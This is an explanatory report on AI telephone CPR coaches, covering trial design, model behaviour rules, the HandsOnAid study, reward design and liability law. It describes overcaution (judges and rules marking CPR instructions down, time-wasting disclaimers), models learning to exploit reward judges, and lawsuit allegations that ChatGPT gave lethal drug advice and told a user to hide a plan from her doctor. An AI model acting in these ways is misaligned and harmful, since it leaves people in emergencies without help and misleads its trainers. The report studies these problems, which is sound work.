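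These trials can be fairly small. In the chatbot study, half of the participants took between 146 and 189 seconds, which suggests a standard deviation of about 32 seconds. With that spread, a trial with about 40 people per group has an 80 percent chance of detecting a 20-second difference in the time to first compression. Testing five languages separately, with two groups each, would take about 400 people. Real stress would increase the spread, so the trials would need more people.

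Silent running then tests the coach on real accents, bad phone lines and unexpected answers without affecting anyone's care. Reviewers should score its instructions without knowing what happened to the patient. As with recorded calls, the sample must include patients who are not in cardiac arrest. If 299 calls produce no dangerous instructions, the earlier formula gives 95 percent confidence that fewer than 1 percent of calls would produce one.

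Good results at this stage don't guarantee that the coach will help, because the caller is still answering the dispatcher, as in the ChatCPR test.

The field trial should begin where usual care is weakest, for example with callers who are waiting in a queue or speaking to a call-taker who cannot give CPR instructions. A dispatcher should be able to take over at any moment. The developers should keep the same version of the model throughout, because a major update mid-trial would make it unclear which version the trial had tested.

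### How many patients a field trial needs

Suppose that 9 percent of patients survive with usual care and that researchers want to detect a rise to 11 percent. The number of patients needed in each group is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5 percent limit on false positives, and the 0.84 to an 80 percent chance of detecting the effect if it is real. With p₁ = 0.09 and p₂ = 0.11,

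n = 7.85 × (0.0819 + 0.0979) / 0.0004 ≈ 3,500

or about 7,000 patients in total, nearly twice as many as the three trials of compression-only instructions had between them.

In the Swedish audit, dispatchers could have given CPR instructions in 560 of 936 cases. At that rate, to find 7,000 suitable patients, the trial would have to screen about 11,700 arrests, or 8 percent of the cases that the CARES registry records in a year. A group of large dispatch centres could screen that many, but one city probably could not.

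The required number depends heavily on the size of the effect:

| Survival with usual care | Survival with the coach | Patients per group |
|---|---|---|
| 9% | 11% | 3,500 |
| 9% | 10% | 13,500 |
| 9% | 9.5% | 53,000 |

A rise of two points is optimistic. If survival falls by about one point per minute of delay, the figure used earlier, the coach would have to get compressions started two minutes sooner for the average patient. If it saved only 30 seconds, survival would rise by about half a point, and the trial would need more than 100,000 patients. The effect also shrinks if the coach doesn't reach everyone assigned to it. If it raises survival by two points among patients whose callers it speaks to, but reaches only half the callers in its group, the group's survival rises by one point and the trial needs almost four times as many patients.

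A first field trial could therefore measure the share of patients who receive compressions within 150 seconds. Detecting a rise from 30 to 40 percent takes only about 350 patients per group. The trial would not prove that the coach saves lives, since compressions that start earlier might also be shallower, but the evidence that earlier CPR helps is strong enough to make the result useful. If compressions did not start sooner, there would be little reason to run the larger trial.

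Researchers could also randomise whole dispatch centres, which is simpler for staff but requires more patients, because patients served by the same centre tend to have similar outcomes. If each centre contributed 200 patients and differences between centres accounted for 1 percent of the variation in survival, the trial would need three times as many patients as one that randomised patients individually.

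### Research without consent

Volunteers in a manikin trial can read about the study and sign a consent form. The researchers should tell them that the scene may be upsetting and that they can stop. For silent running, an ethics committee can often waive consent because the study doesn't change anyone's care. The committee still has to decide who may hear and store the recordings, which contain names, addresses and sometimes a death.

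A patient in cardiac arrest cannot consent to a field trial, and the relative on the phone has no time to consider it. Even a 20-second explanation would lower each patient's chance of survival by about a third of a percentage point, causing about 23 more deaths among 7,000 patients.

Since 1996, US rules have allowed some emergency research without prior consent. The patient's condition must be life-threatening, and the available treatments must be unproven or unsatisfactory. The study must offer the patient a prospect of direct benefit, and it must be impractical to do the research only with people who can consent. Before the trial starts, researchers must consult the communities where it will take place and publicly announce its plans and risks. An independent committee monitors the results. The researchers must also tell the patient or family about the study as soon as they can, and let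 them end the patient's participation.

Developers could argue that telephone CPR is unsatisfactory because most patients die despite it. That argument is much stronger where callers get no instructions than where an experienced dispatcher answers within seconds. This is another reason to start with the worst-served callers. EU rules for medical device trials also let researchers seek consent afterwards in an emergency, but only if the study adds minimal risk and burden compared with standard treatment.

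These rules were written mainly with the patient in mind. In a coaching trial, the caller is also part of the experiment, and may later learn that a computer randomly chose who would help them try to save their husband or wife. Researchers should ask people who have made such calls how they would want to be told, and offer support to every caller, including those whose relative died.

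## Training a model to coach

The training data for a general language model already includes plenty of first aid material. The model's developer has also trained it to be careful with advice that could hurt somebody. That caution can do harm in an emergency, so anyone building a coach on the model needs to know which rules it already follows.

### What developers tell models to do when a life is at risk

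OpenAI's Model Spec is a public document describing how its models should behave. Under the October 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025), a model should "proactively try to prevent" imminent real-world harm, but avoid advice that could cause immediate physical injury if it were wrong. It must not be "prescriptive about the solution", and should instead admit its lack of training, suggest precautions and give generic advice.

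In one of the rule's examples, a user smells gas in the kitchen. In the approved answer, the model says the user "might consider leaving the area immediately" and adds that it is not a trained professional. In another, a stranger is lingering outside the user's home. The model may tell the user to call emergency services, but it oversteps if it says it is contacting the police itself.

Both examples are awkward for a coach. Callers respond better to a plain instruction than to a tentative one, and a coach sometimes has to place the call because the only helper's hands are busy. A company building a coach could not have turned the rule off, because OpenAI had placed it at the "root" level, which, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, nobody can override in any conversation. The company could change a separate rule against definitive medical advice, which was at the developer level.

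OpenAI has since replaced that version with one organised around five values, including harm minimisation and care (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, 29 October 2026). Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains that minimising harm includes accounting for the foreseeable consequences of the model's actions, and that care includes following professional norms. By those standards, a vague answer to someone kneeling beside an unresponsive man is hard to defend, because the consequences are foreseeable and the professional norm is to tell the caller what to do.

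*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) compares the two versions of the Model Spec and finds them similar in philosophy and practice. Its main criticism is that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), a report from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, cites OpenAI as saying that its current models do not yet fully reflect the revision.

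Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026 version) is closer to what a coach needs. Companies that build products on Claude can restrict what it talks about, but whatever they instruct, Claude should by default refer users to emergency services or give basic safety information when a life is at risk. Anthropic also lists needless disclaimers and over-cautious medical answers among the failures it wants Claude to avoid. The emergency rule is only a minimum, though. An airline's customer service bot could satisfy it by saying "Call 911", but someone alone with a patient also needs instructions for helping them.

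### When judges marked CPR instructions as a breach

*SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) tested whether 16 models follow their developers' published rules. One language model wrote 20 test prompts for each rule, the tested models answered them, and other language models judged whether each answer complied.

Most models scored poorly on OpenAI's imminent-harm rule. Ahmed and colleagues read the judges' explanations and found that the judges had marked answers down for trying to prevent the harm directly instead of giving strong disclaimers and generic advice. In one example, every model shown failed because it explained how to do CPR. A low score on this rule therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a model ignored someone in danger.

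Ahmed and colleagues blame the wording of the rule and judges that applied it literally rather than as intended. The wording is mostly at fault, because a rule that asks for generic advice and forbids being prescriptive does exclude "Push down as hard as you can". A judge that reports this is applying the rule correctly.

The audited models are now old, but the problem matters more in training than in an audit. Ahmed and colleagues point out that developers increasingly use written rules as a training signal. If the judge penalises CPR instructions during training, the model will learn to stop giving them.

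### Which rule should give way

The action threshold worked out earlier can settle the conflict. Advice that might hurt someone is still right if withholding it would probably hurt them more, and for chest compressions the difference is large. The rule against risky advice should therefore not apply when a life is in danger within minutes, public first aid guidelines recommend the step for untrained people, and taking the step when it isn't needed would do much less harm than leaving it out when it is.

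The rule should still apply to a caller who wants to cut a hole in a choking man's throat with a kitchen knife. Public guidelines don't include this, a layperson will probably get it wrong, and the attempt could kill someone whom back blows would have saved.

A replacement rule could read: "If someone may die within minutes, get emergency services on the line and give the first step that public guidelines recommend for untrained helpers. Give it as an instruction, with no disclaimer before it. If no guideline covers the step, say so and bring in a professional."

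The model should leave out the disclaimer. "I'm not a trained professional, so please treat this as general information and follow the advice of emergency services" takes almost 8 seconds to say and tells the caller nothing useful. At the rate of loss used earlier, that delay leads to about one more death in every 800 cardiac arrests. The app can display the same words when somebody installs it.

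Because models make mistakes, the coach should be restricted to steps from an approved protocol. This protects the patient better than a disclaimer, since a caller can only respond to a warning by hesitating. If a model is too unreliable even with that restriction, it should connect the caller to a human instead of coaching.

### HandsOnAid, a first aid model on a phone

*HandsOnAid* (November 2026), by three researchers at the Islamic University of Technology in Dhaka, tests how much training can improve a very small model. The researchers started with Google's Gemma 2B, which has about two billion parameters, the numbers set during training, and is small enough to run on a phone offline. They fine-tuned it, or trained it further, on FirstAidQA, a synthetic dataset of 5,550 first aid questions and answers. The answers average 44 words. Training took 75 minutes on one graphics card.

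For the test, the researchers wrote 41 new questions with help from Claude Fable 5, along with reference answers based on ANZCOR, the Australian and New Zealand resuscitation guidelines. A medical professional checked them. Each of the model's answers received a score from 0 to 5. A 5 meant a layperson could follow the answer alone from start to finish, and an answer that only said to call emergency services could get at most 2.

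Twelve safety overrides capped the score at 1, however good the rest of the answer was. The errors that triggered them included pulling an embedded object out of a wound, giving food or water to an unconscious person, and relying on pressure alone after it had clearly failed to stop bleeding from a limb.

The researchers compared seven configurations. In the table, "flagged" means that at least one judge found an override among the 41 answers.

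| Configuration | Mean score | Answers flagged | Average words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1.26 | 16 | 134 |
| Original model with retrieval | 1.39 | 19 | 162 |
| Fine-tuned model | 2.34 | 9 | 43 |
| Fine-tuned, stored at higher precision | 2.32 | 11 | 43 |
| Fine-tuned, second try if the answer is too short | 2.36 | 8 | 45 |
| Fine-tuned, with a safety check | 2.32 | 9 | 42 |
| Fine-tuned, with retrieval | 2.51 | 8 | 43 |

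Fine-tuning improved 34 of the 41 answers and made five worse. None of the additions to the fine-tuned model made a statistically significant difference. No judge gave even the best configuration a 5, and 13 percent of its scores were 0 or 1. The researchers call the model a prototype that is not ready for emergencies.

#### How far to trust the judges

Four large models from different companies scored every answer, with the configuration that produced it hidden. The researchers left out Google's Gemini because Google also makes Gemma, and models may give higher scores to answers from their own family.

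They also hid 45 control answers among the real ones. Some were the reference answers, some only said to call for help, some sounded fluent but were useless, and six contained a deliberately dangerous instruction. All four judges scored every control in the right range and caught all six dangerous instructions. A medical professional later scored 40 of the real answers and ranked the four configurations in that sample in the same order as the judges.

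Others should copy this practice, but six planted dangers are too few. By the formula used for ChatCPR's 12 calls, a judge that misses 39 percent of dangerous instructions would still have a 5 percent chance of catching all six. The controls were also extreme cases, while most real answers fell in the middle. On those answers, any two judges gave the same score only 53 to 64 percent of the time, though they were nearly always within one point of each other. Scores like these can show that fine-tuning helped by about a point, but they can't reliably show whether retrieval added 0.17.

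#### What the training data left out

Some of the fine-tuned model's worst answers concern steps that rarely appear in its training data. Only 5 of the 4,441 training answers include the word "tourniquet". In response to a test question about a forearm wound still bleeding after ten minutes of firm pressure, the model advised applying pressure for another 10 to 20 minutes and then repeating that. When asked about a conscious adult who was choking, it advised starting CPR immediately.

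Retrieval, in which software looks up relevant text and gives it to the model before it answers, did little about these gaps. The software looked up the closest match in the same training data, so it could not supply anything that was missing. Retrieval made four answers clearly better and four clearly worse, depending on whether the retrieved example followed the guidelines. The researchers had also switched it off for seven topics where they knew the data were weak, including tourniquets. The experiment therefore provides very little evidence about retrieval from an official protocol, which is the version a coach would use.

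The safety check failed for a related reason. The same small model labelled its own answers safe or unsafe, and a fixed message replaced any it labelled unsafe. But a model that can't identify when a tourniquet is necessary is unlikely to label an answer unsafe for omitting one. The replacement message told the user to keep the person still, watch their breathing and give no food, drink or medicine. This advice is harmless for many patients, but someone with a severed artery would bleed to death while the helper followed it.

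#### Seven seconds of silence

On a Google Pixel 7 Pro in airplane mode, the first text appeared after an average of 6.9 seconds and the full answer after 14.9. The model then produced words faster than anybody could speak them, so the main problem is the wait before each reply.

A 6.9-second wait is tolerable for one written answer, but the delays add up in the earlier CPR script, where "push" comes in the sixth instruction. Six such waits total 41 seconds, which would lower a 10 percent chance of survival by about 0.7 percentage points. An app can avoid most of this delay by playing recordings of the standard instructions immediately. The model then only has to handle answers that the recordings don't cover.

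### Instructions, fine-tuning or practice calls

The simplest way to make a coach is to give an unmodified general model good written instructions, as the ChatCPR team did. Retrieval can add the right reference text. In *Expert-Guided Prompting and Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Emergency Medical Service Question Answering*, Ge, Murtaza and colleagues (2025) tested a refined form of retrieval on exam questions for ambulance staff. Their system first identified a question's subject, such as trauma or airways, and the level of qualification it was meant for, then searched mainly for material on that subject. This improved accuracy by up to 4.59 percent over ordinary retrieval. Their 32-billion-parameter models also passed every simulated certification exam, although a multiple-choice exam doesn't test whether a model can talk to a frightened person.

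Retrieval is now available commercially too. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* lists healthcare configurations from November 2026 that search a dedicated medical index and return answers with citations. That suits someone comparing treatments at a desk, but someone calling about a cardiac arrest can't wait for a search and doesn't need citations.

A coach may not need to search for the right protocol. Thirty protocols of 300 words each come to 9,000 words, which a large current model can keep in its context for the whole call. The HandsOnAid phone test allowed only about 770 words for the instructions, the question and the answer together, so a small offline model needs software to pick the protocol. If the software picks the wrong one, the coach's instructions will be wrong too. When a caller says "he's snoring", the software should pick the protocol for an unresponsive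 person, not one about sleep.

Fine-tuning is better at changing how a model responds than at keeping its facts current. It cut the HandsOnAid answers from 134 words to 43, and coaching requires short answers. But question-and-answer pairs teach a model to give all its advice in one reply. They include no examples of a caller who puts a hand in the wrong place and needs to be corrected.

Reinforcement learning can teach a model to coach. The model tries a task many times, software scores each attempt, and training makes the better-scoring behaviour more likely. In *ArGen*, Madan (2025) trained a medical information assistant this way, using scores from language model judges and explicit rules. The training method, GRPO, compares several attempts at the same task and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The assistant got 70.9 percent better at staying within its role.

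ArGen proposes, among other things, that a system should withdraw from requests outside its role. An emergency coach would need an exception, because a woman doing chest compressions who asks what to do about a barking dog still needs the coach to stay with her.

Training should score a coaching model on the whole conversation. If each reply is scored separately, the safest strategy is to say everything at once, because the model gets no credit for what it could say next. On present evidence, the most sensible approach is to give a general model approved protocols, then use reinforcement learning on practice calls to improve how it uses them. Fine-tuning on written answers is mainly worthwhile when the model has to be small enough to run on a phone.

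### Callers who panic and mishear

A language model can play the caller in practice calls, but it should not also decide what happens to the patient. An ordinary program can track the facts, such as whether the patient's heart has stopped and where the caller's hands are, and supply the language model with what the caller can see. Otherwise, the language model may make up a recovery because the coach sounded convincing.

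| What the simulated caller does | What the coach should learn to do |
|---|---|
| Panics and keeps repeating "please hurry" | Say that help is coming, then repeat one short instruction |
| Mishears, and puts her hands on the stomach | Ask where her hands are |
| Says he is breathing when he is gasping | Ask what the breathing looks and sounds like |
| Says "I'm doing it" but hasn't started | Ask her to count aloud |
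| Goes quiet because she has gone to open the door | Call her back to the patient |

The program should also choose these behaviours at random, roughly as often as they occur in real calls. Without this randomness, simulated people can behave too consistently, as they did in the experiment by Bean and colleagues. Developers can check the simulation against timings from real calls. Scottish callers who feared doing harm were slow to start, for example, so if simulated callers with the same fear start after five seconds, the model is training on unrealistic calls.

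Some practice calls should be about people who have fainted or had a seizure, because a model trained only on cardiac arrests will learn to order CPR for everybody. Some calls should also run through speech software with background noise, because a caller cannot mishear typed messages.

### A reward for one call

Suppose that in one practice call, a man has collapsed and is gasping, his wife is alone with him, and no dispatcher will be free to coach her for five minutes. The first correct action is a chest compression. An illustrative reward for the coach is

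R = 300 − t + 5c + 600e − 1000d

where

- t is the number of seconds until the first compression, or 300 if there is none within five minutes;
- c is how many of four steps the coach confirms: that he is flat on the floor, her hands are in place, she is counting, and the door is unlocked;
- e is 1 if the call to emergency services goes through in the first minute, and 0 if not;
- d is the number of dangerous instructions.

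One point is worth one second of delay. The penalty for failing to get an ambulance is 600 points because a 10 percent chance of survival that falls by one percentage point a minute reaches zero in 600 seconds, and without an ambulance the patient loses nearly all of that chance. Each step earns its five points only once, because otherwise the model would learn to keep asking the same question. The penalty for a dangerous instruction is larger than the 920 points a coach could earn from everything else, so any call that contains one ends with a negative score.

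The judge should decide what counts as dangerous from what the coach knew at the time. If a woman clearly says her husband is not awake and not breathing normally, the coach is right to have her start CPR, even if he turns out to have fainted. Telling her to stop because he gasped is dangerous even if he survives.

The table compares five invented attempts at this call. The last column shows how many items each would tick on a ten-item checklist.

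| Attempt | t | c | e | d | Reward | Checklist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: short steps, checked as it goes | 95 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 820 | 7 |
| B: explains everything first | 150 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 755 | 10 |
| C: starts fast, then says to stop when he gasps | 80 | 3 | 1 | 1 | −165 | 9 |
| D: gets the ambulance called, gives no instructions | 300 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 600 | 1 |
| E: coaches well but never has anyone call | 75 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 240 | 8 |

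GRPO compares each attempt's reward with the average. The average here is 450, so training would reinforce A most, then B and D, and discourage C and E. As the bad attempts become rarer, the average rises. Once only A and B are left, it is 787.5, and B falls below it too.

The average checklist score is 7. Training on the checklist alone would reinforce B, C and E, and neither reinforce nor discourage A. The model would therefore learn from one coach that stops CPR and another that never gets an ambulance.

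#### Why checklists make answers longer

A checklist doesn't penalize delay, so a model trained on one learns to keep talking until it has covered every item. The reward above deducts 6 points for a 15-word sentence, but only if the model says it before the first compression.

The training method can also make replies longer. Madan cites research showing that GRPO itself has this bias. Penalties for dangerous content encourage shorter replies, since a longer reply has more room for mistakes. In the HandsOnAid test, the configuration with the longest replies also had the most replies flagged.

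#### What the reward cannot guarantee

Attempt A earns 220 points more than D, which only gets the ambulance called, and a dangerous instruction loses 1,000 points. Coaching therefore scores higher on average until 22 percent of calls contain a dangerous instruction, a rate far too high for release. Raising the penalty to 10,000 points would lower the break-even rate to 2.2 percent, but a few calls with dangerous instructions would then dominate training. The model should instead have to pass a separate test before release that limits how often it gives dangerous instructions.

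A model in training will also learn to exploit its judge's mistakes, so it helps to leave the judge as little to decide as possible. The simulation already records when the first compression happens and whether the emergency call went through, so a judge is necessary only for the dangerous instructions and perhaps the confirmations. Developers should include hidden controls throughout training, as HandsOnAid did in its test. One should be a correct CPR instruction with no disclaimer, because a judge that marks it as a breach will penalize the model for coaching correctly.

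### Updating the coach when guidelines change

When a protocol changes, a coach that reads its steps from the protocol can use the new version on the next call, but a fine-tuned model needs corrected examples and another round of training. For something the size of HandsOnAid, the training takes little over an hour. Every phone then has to download the new model, and a phone on a boat may not do so for weeks.

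Reference answers, checklists, judges' instructions and simulated callers may also contain the old guideline, and any of them may lower the model's score for following the current one. A rubric can also be wrong for the country. The HandsOnAid overrides classify abdominal thrusts for choking as dangerous at any age, as the Australian and New Zealand guidelines do. American guidelines recommend them for adults after back blows, so an answer that correctly recommends them in Chicago would get at most 1 out of 5. Rubrics, like protocols, therefore need to specify a country and a date.

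A keyword search can help find old material. In the HandsOnAid study, a keyword search found 41 training answers that mention abdominal thrusts or the Heimlich manoeuvre and only one that mentions chest thrusts. This kind of search may miss answers that describe the movement without naming it, so someone should also read a sample of the answers.

Updating a model can break things that used to work, known as a regression, even when the change has nothing to do with first aid. In June 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to its o4-mini model in under a week. The update was meant to improve the length of replies, but automated monitoring detected a rise in flagged content. In January 2026, the company accidentally reduced the reasoning time of one of its ChatGPT models in a particular setting, and it reversed the change in early February. A similar change to the model behind a coach could affect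 both its judgement and its speed, even if the coach's developers had changed nothing. They should therefore keep the coach on a specific model version and retest before switching to another.

*Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes OpenAI's general test suite for this kind of checking, which measures how well models follow the Model Spec. A coach needs its own suite, covering the practice calls that earlier versions failed and every task that the latest guideline affects. Using the same sample-size formula as for the field trial, developers need about 770 simulated calls with each version to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in dangerous instructions from 1 to 3 percent. Software can easily run that many calls, which would be too many for actors.

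The test suite should also cover tasks that should stay the same. After an update to the American choking protocol for adults, the tests should include an adult in Chicago, an adult in Sydney and a baby in each city. Only the answer for the adult in Chicago should change. If the coach now suggests abdominal thrusts for a baby, developers should delay the coach's update.

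## Who is responsible when coached care goes wrong

When coached care goes wrong, someone in an office may have made the decisive mistake months earlier. The layperson, the company that developed the AI, the organisation that deploys it, and the dispatch service can all share control over the outcome.

### One shortened question

Suppose a hotel chain licenses an AI coach for its guest app. The developer's protocol asks whether an unconscious person is breathing normally. The chain shortens this to "Is he breathing?" because it sounds friendlier. A guest collapses and his wife opens the coach. She answers, "Yes, he's snoring," and the coach spends a minute having her roll him onto his side. When a dispatcher answers, the coach reports an unconscious man who is breathing. The dispatcher takes other details for another minute, then asks about the breathing, recognises the snoring as gasping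 and starts CPR instructions, but the man dies.

| Step | Wife | Developer | Hotel chain | Dispatch service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The chain edits the question | Knows nothing about it | Allows edits and could test them | Makes the edit, perhaps without knowing why "normally" matters | Doesn't know the coach exists |
| The coach has her roll him over | Hears the snoring but can't interpret it | Decided how the model treats snoring | Chose the wording | Not yet on the line |
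| The coach reports "breathing" | Has no reason to object | Designed the handover | Could have rehearsed it with local dispatchers | Knows only what the coach reports |
| The dispatcher waits a minute to ask again | Could answer at once | Has no control | Has no control | Controls the questions and knows what snoring can mean |
| Afterwards | Remembers saying yes | Holds the coach's logs | Knows which wording was live | Holds the call recording |

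The wife answered truthfully and did what she was told, so blaming her would be unreasonable. The hotel chain made the central mistake, but the developer could have prevented it by locking that question or by rerunning its tests on the edited script. The dispatcher added a minute, half of the delay, but this is easier to excuse because the coach had passed on a conclusion ("breathing") instead of what the wife had heard ("snoring").

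A court might award the family nothing, because in an ordinary US negligence case they must show that the mistake more likely than not caused the death. At the rate of loss used earlier, a two-minute delay lowers a 10 percent chance of survival by about two percentage points, so the man would very probably have died even without the delay. In the best group in the CARES table, 37 percent of patients survived, so on averages alone the family would not meet that standard even if the coach had prevented CPR altogether. Some states let families claim for a lost chance of survival instead.

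Individual cases can have different outcomes. *Medical Malpractice Claims for Sports Cardiology Cases Among Young Athletes* lists an $8 million award against a school district in 2017 over a 15-year-old football player who died with no AED available, and a $5.25 million settlement over a 16-year-old who got no CPR and whose school had an AED that nobody used. Schools have a duty of care to their pupils, and a fit teenager has a better chance of survival than the average patient.

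### What protects the helper

Good Samaritan laws protect people who help voluntarily in an emergency from being sued over honest mistakes. California gave physicians this protection in 1959 and all other states followed, according to *Motivation of emergency medical services volunteers*. EBSCO reports that New Hampshire and New York protect any bystander who makes a reasonable effort, while some states protect only medical personnel. Paterick (2023) argues in *Legal Liability and Basic/Advanced Cardiac Life Support* that uniform laws in all 50 states could improve outcomes for many people in cardiac arrest.

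The protection usually doesn't cover gross negligence, which is conduct far worse than an ordinary mistake, or deliberate or reckless harm. Pressing in the wrong place is an ordinary mistake, but cutting into a choking man's throat after a dispatcher has said not to might well be gross negligence. The federal Cardiac Arrest Survival Act of 2000, which protects people who use AEDs, has a similar exception, according to J. J. Keller's *Laws and liability*.

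*Influencing factors of public willingness to implement cardiopulmonary resuscitation* reports that surveys in China, the United Kingdom and Italy found that many people worry about lawsuits after giving CPR. In the United States, at least, this worry is mostly misplaced. Medical Xpress' *Legal risk of not performing CPR higher than providing lifesaving assistance* (2019) describes a preliminary study of 170 lawsuits over CPR from 1989 to 2019. Only three alleged battery (unlawful physical contact) for giving CPR, and the bystander won two of them. The other 167 alleged negligence. Damages for performing CPR totaled about $120,000, compared with more than $620 million for delaying it.

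US bystanders usually have no legal duty to help, so these totals don't mean that a passer-by who does nothing is likely to be sued. Most defendants in the expensive cases were presumably institutions with a duty of care. Judging by these figures, a company that offers a coach may face a larger legal risk from failing to get CPR started than from starting it on someone who had only fainted.

### What protects the dispatcher

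Good Samaritan laws generally don't cover dispatchers, who give instructions as part of a paid job. Many US states instead protect emergency call centres and their staff from lawsuits over ordinary mistakes, but not over gross negligence or worse. Courts have also held that a public agency's duty to the public as a whole is not automatically a duty to each caller.

A promise of help can create a legal duty to the caller. In *DeLong v. County of Erie* (1983), a woman reported a burglar and a call-taker told her that help would come right away. Police went to the wrong address, and the intruder killed her. New York's highest court upheld damages because the assurance had helped create a specific duty to her. Even without the legal risk, an AI coach should not say that an ambulance is coming until it knows that one is.

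### Why an AI coach fits neither

The wife in the hotel volunteered and acted in good faith, so she would probably have Good Samaritan protection in most states, whether her instructions came from a person or from software. A court might still ask whether it was reasonable to trust the app, and apparently no court has answered that question for a live emergency.

The companies are in a weaker position. Good Samaritan laws are meant for someone who happens to be there, expects no payment and has seconds to decide, whereas a developer promotes its product and can spend months on each instruction. Dispatcher immunity might extend to a developer whose coach runs inside a public call centre, but it seems unlikely to cover a developer whose coach works for a hotel chain.

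Mike Hogarth, one of ChatCPR's authors, told UC San Diego that bystanders now have strong legal protection when they perform CPR. He said that how this protection extends to AI-enabled CPR "is a challenge that needs to be addressed". The question matters for ChatCPR because its makers invite any developer or organisation to adapt and deploy it. Desai, Ayers and Horvat hope that technology companies will build it into assistants such as Siri and ChatGPT. Three different parties could then write the instructions, supply the model and ship the assistant.

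### US device rules and state chatbot laws

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether software is a medical device largely from its intended use, meaning what the maker designs and promotes it to do. Under the agency's 2022 policy on medical apps, an electronic encyclopedia of first aid is not a device. But a 2016 federal regulation created a category for CPR aids that give rescuers feedback as they work and may also coach them through the steps. An AI coach that times a caller's counting and says "faster" comes close to that description. Congress has exempted some software that supports medical decisions, but only when its users are health professionals.

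It is less clear how the FDA should treat a general chatbot that does the same thing when somebody happens to ask. Song, Luan and Chen (2026), in *Establishing AI-driven evaluation standards and human-in-the-loop guidance*, argue that regulators still need to decide when such software becomes a medical device. They would place live guidance during a cardiac arrest in one of the top two categories of an international four-category risk framework, and software for routine CPR practice in one of the bottom two.

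A rule based on a product's intended use can reward companies for being vague about that use. A company that calls its product a CPR coach and tests it may take on the duties of a device maker, while a company whose chatbot gives similar instructions under a "not medical advice" label may avoid them. Regulators could reduce this problem by looking at what a chatbot regularly does as well as what its maker calls it.

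State chatbot laws deal with a narrower danger, suicide. New York's law on AI companions, in force since November 2025, requires operators to have a protocol for detecting suicidal thoughts and referring users to crisis services. California's Senate Bill 243, in force since January 2026, requires operators of companion chatbots to have and publish a similar protocol, and lets people harmed by a violation sue. Both laws also require operators to disclose that the user is talking to an AI. Neither requires a chatbot to respond correctly to a cardiac arrest, so a companion app could comply with both and still suggest a doctor's visit to a man whose wife is in cardiac arrest and gasping.

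### European rules

The EU AI Act puts its strictest duties on "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists these uses, which include AI that evaluates and classifies emergency calls, sets priorities for sending emergency services, or triages emergency patients. Software like Copenhagen's, which classified calls by whether they were about a cardiac arrest, fits this wording well. A coach that only gives CPR steps, once a dispatcher has recognised the arrest, probably doesn't. A coach that decides whether to call an ambulance is harder to classify.

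Song and colleagues say that real-time guidance systems explicitly qualify as high-risk under Annex III, but the annex doesn't mention coaching. Such a system could still be high-risk as a medical device. The law firm Paul, Weiss reports that the European Commission has published draft guidelines on classifying high-risk systems. Those guidelines may help settle borderline cases.

A set of amendments called the Digital Omnibus has postponed the high-risk duties. It came into force on 27 July 2026 (Lewis Silkin, 2026).

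| European rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Telling people that they are dealing with an AI | 2 August 2026 |
| New product liability rules, which cover software | Products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 |
| High-risk duties for the uses in Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk duties for AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028 |

*EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) notes that the act's disclosure duty was not postponed. The high-risk duties were, so until December 2027 a company could put an AI call classifier on the European market without meeting them, though other law, including medical device law, may already apply.

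The new Product Liability Directive may matter more to a bereaved family. It treats software, including AI, as a product, and makers can be liable for defective products even if they were not careless. They can't exclude this liability in their terms of use, and Song and colleagues note that generic disclaimers may not protect the provider of a medical guidance system. If a case is too technical for the family to prove fully, a court can presume that the product was defective or that the defect caused the harm. The family must still show that the defect or the causal link is likely, and a causal link is hard to show when most patients die anyway.

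Free, open-source software supplied outside any commercial activity is exempt. ChatCPR's researchers would probably be exempt, but a company that built their work into a paid app would not.

The hotel chain could count as a maker under both sets of rules. Mills (2026) writes in *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve* that an organisation takes on the provider's duties if it rebrands or substantially modifies another company's high-risk system, or repurposes a system for a high-risk use. Changing one question could be a substantial modification here, because it determined whether the coach could recognise a cardiac arrest.

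### The 2026 lawsuits

In three lawsuits filed in San Francisco in 2026, the plaintiffs blame ChatGPT's medical advice for two deaths and a near-fatal illness. All three cases concern GPT-4o, which OpenAI retired from ChatGPT in February 2026. The accounts below are the plaintiffs' allegations, and apparently no court has ruled on them.

Sam Nelson died of an accidental overdose in May 2025. His parents' lawyers at Tech Justice Law say in *Parents Sue OpenAI After ChatGPT Medical Advice Results in Overdose Death* that ChatGPT encouraged increasingly dangerous behaviour for months. They say that on his last day it recommended a lethal combination of drugs, failed to recognise physical signs that he was dying, and did not tell him to get medical help. OpenAI called the situation heartbreaking and said it was continuously working to improve ChatGPT's safety.

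**Winters (July).** Scott Winters, a Florida pastor, had recurrent dizzy spells. He says ChatGPT advised him to stay at home and limit his movement, and later told him that tenderness in his groin was probably not dangerous. The next day he was in hospital with a blood clot in his lungs. ARY News' *ChatGPT advice kept man from seeking medical treatment* (2026) quotes OpenAI's response that blaming chatbots for the whole outcome "oversimplifies a much bigger challenge". The company also said ChatGPT is not a doctor and should never replace medical care.

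**Wan (October).** Bowen Wan, who was 31 and had epilepsy, died in February 2026. Her parents say ChatGPT made a plan for her to stop her medication over about 25 days and advised her not to tell her doctor. OpenAI called the case "incredibly heartbreaking" and said she had used an older version that is no longer available, according to EconoTimes' *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug* (2026). The drug's label allows a staged reduction over as little as two weeks, so the alleged advice not to tell her doctor may matter more in court than the speed of the reduction.

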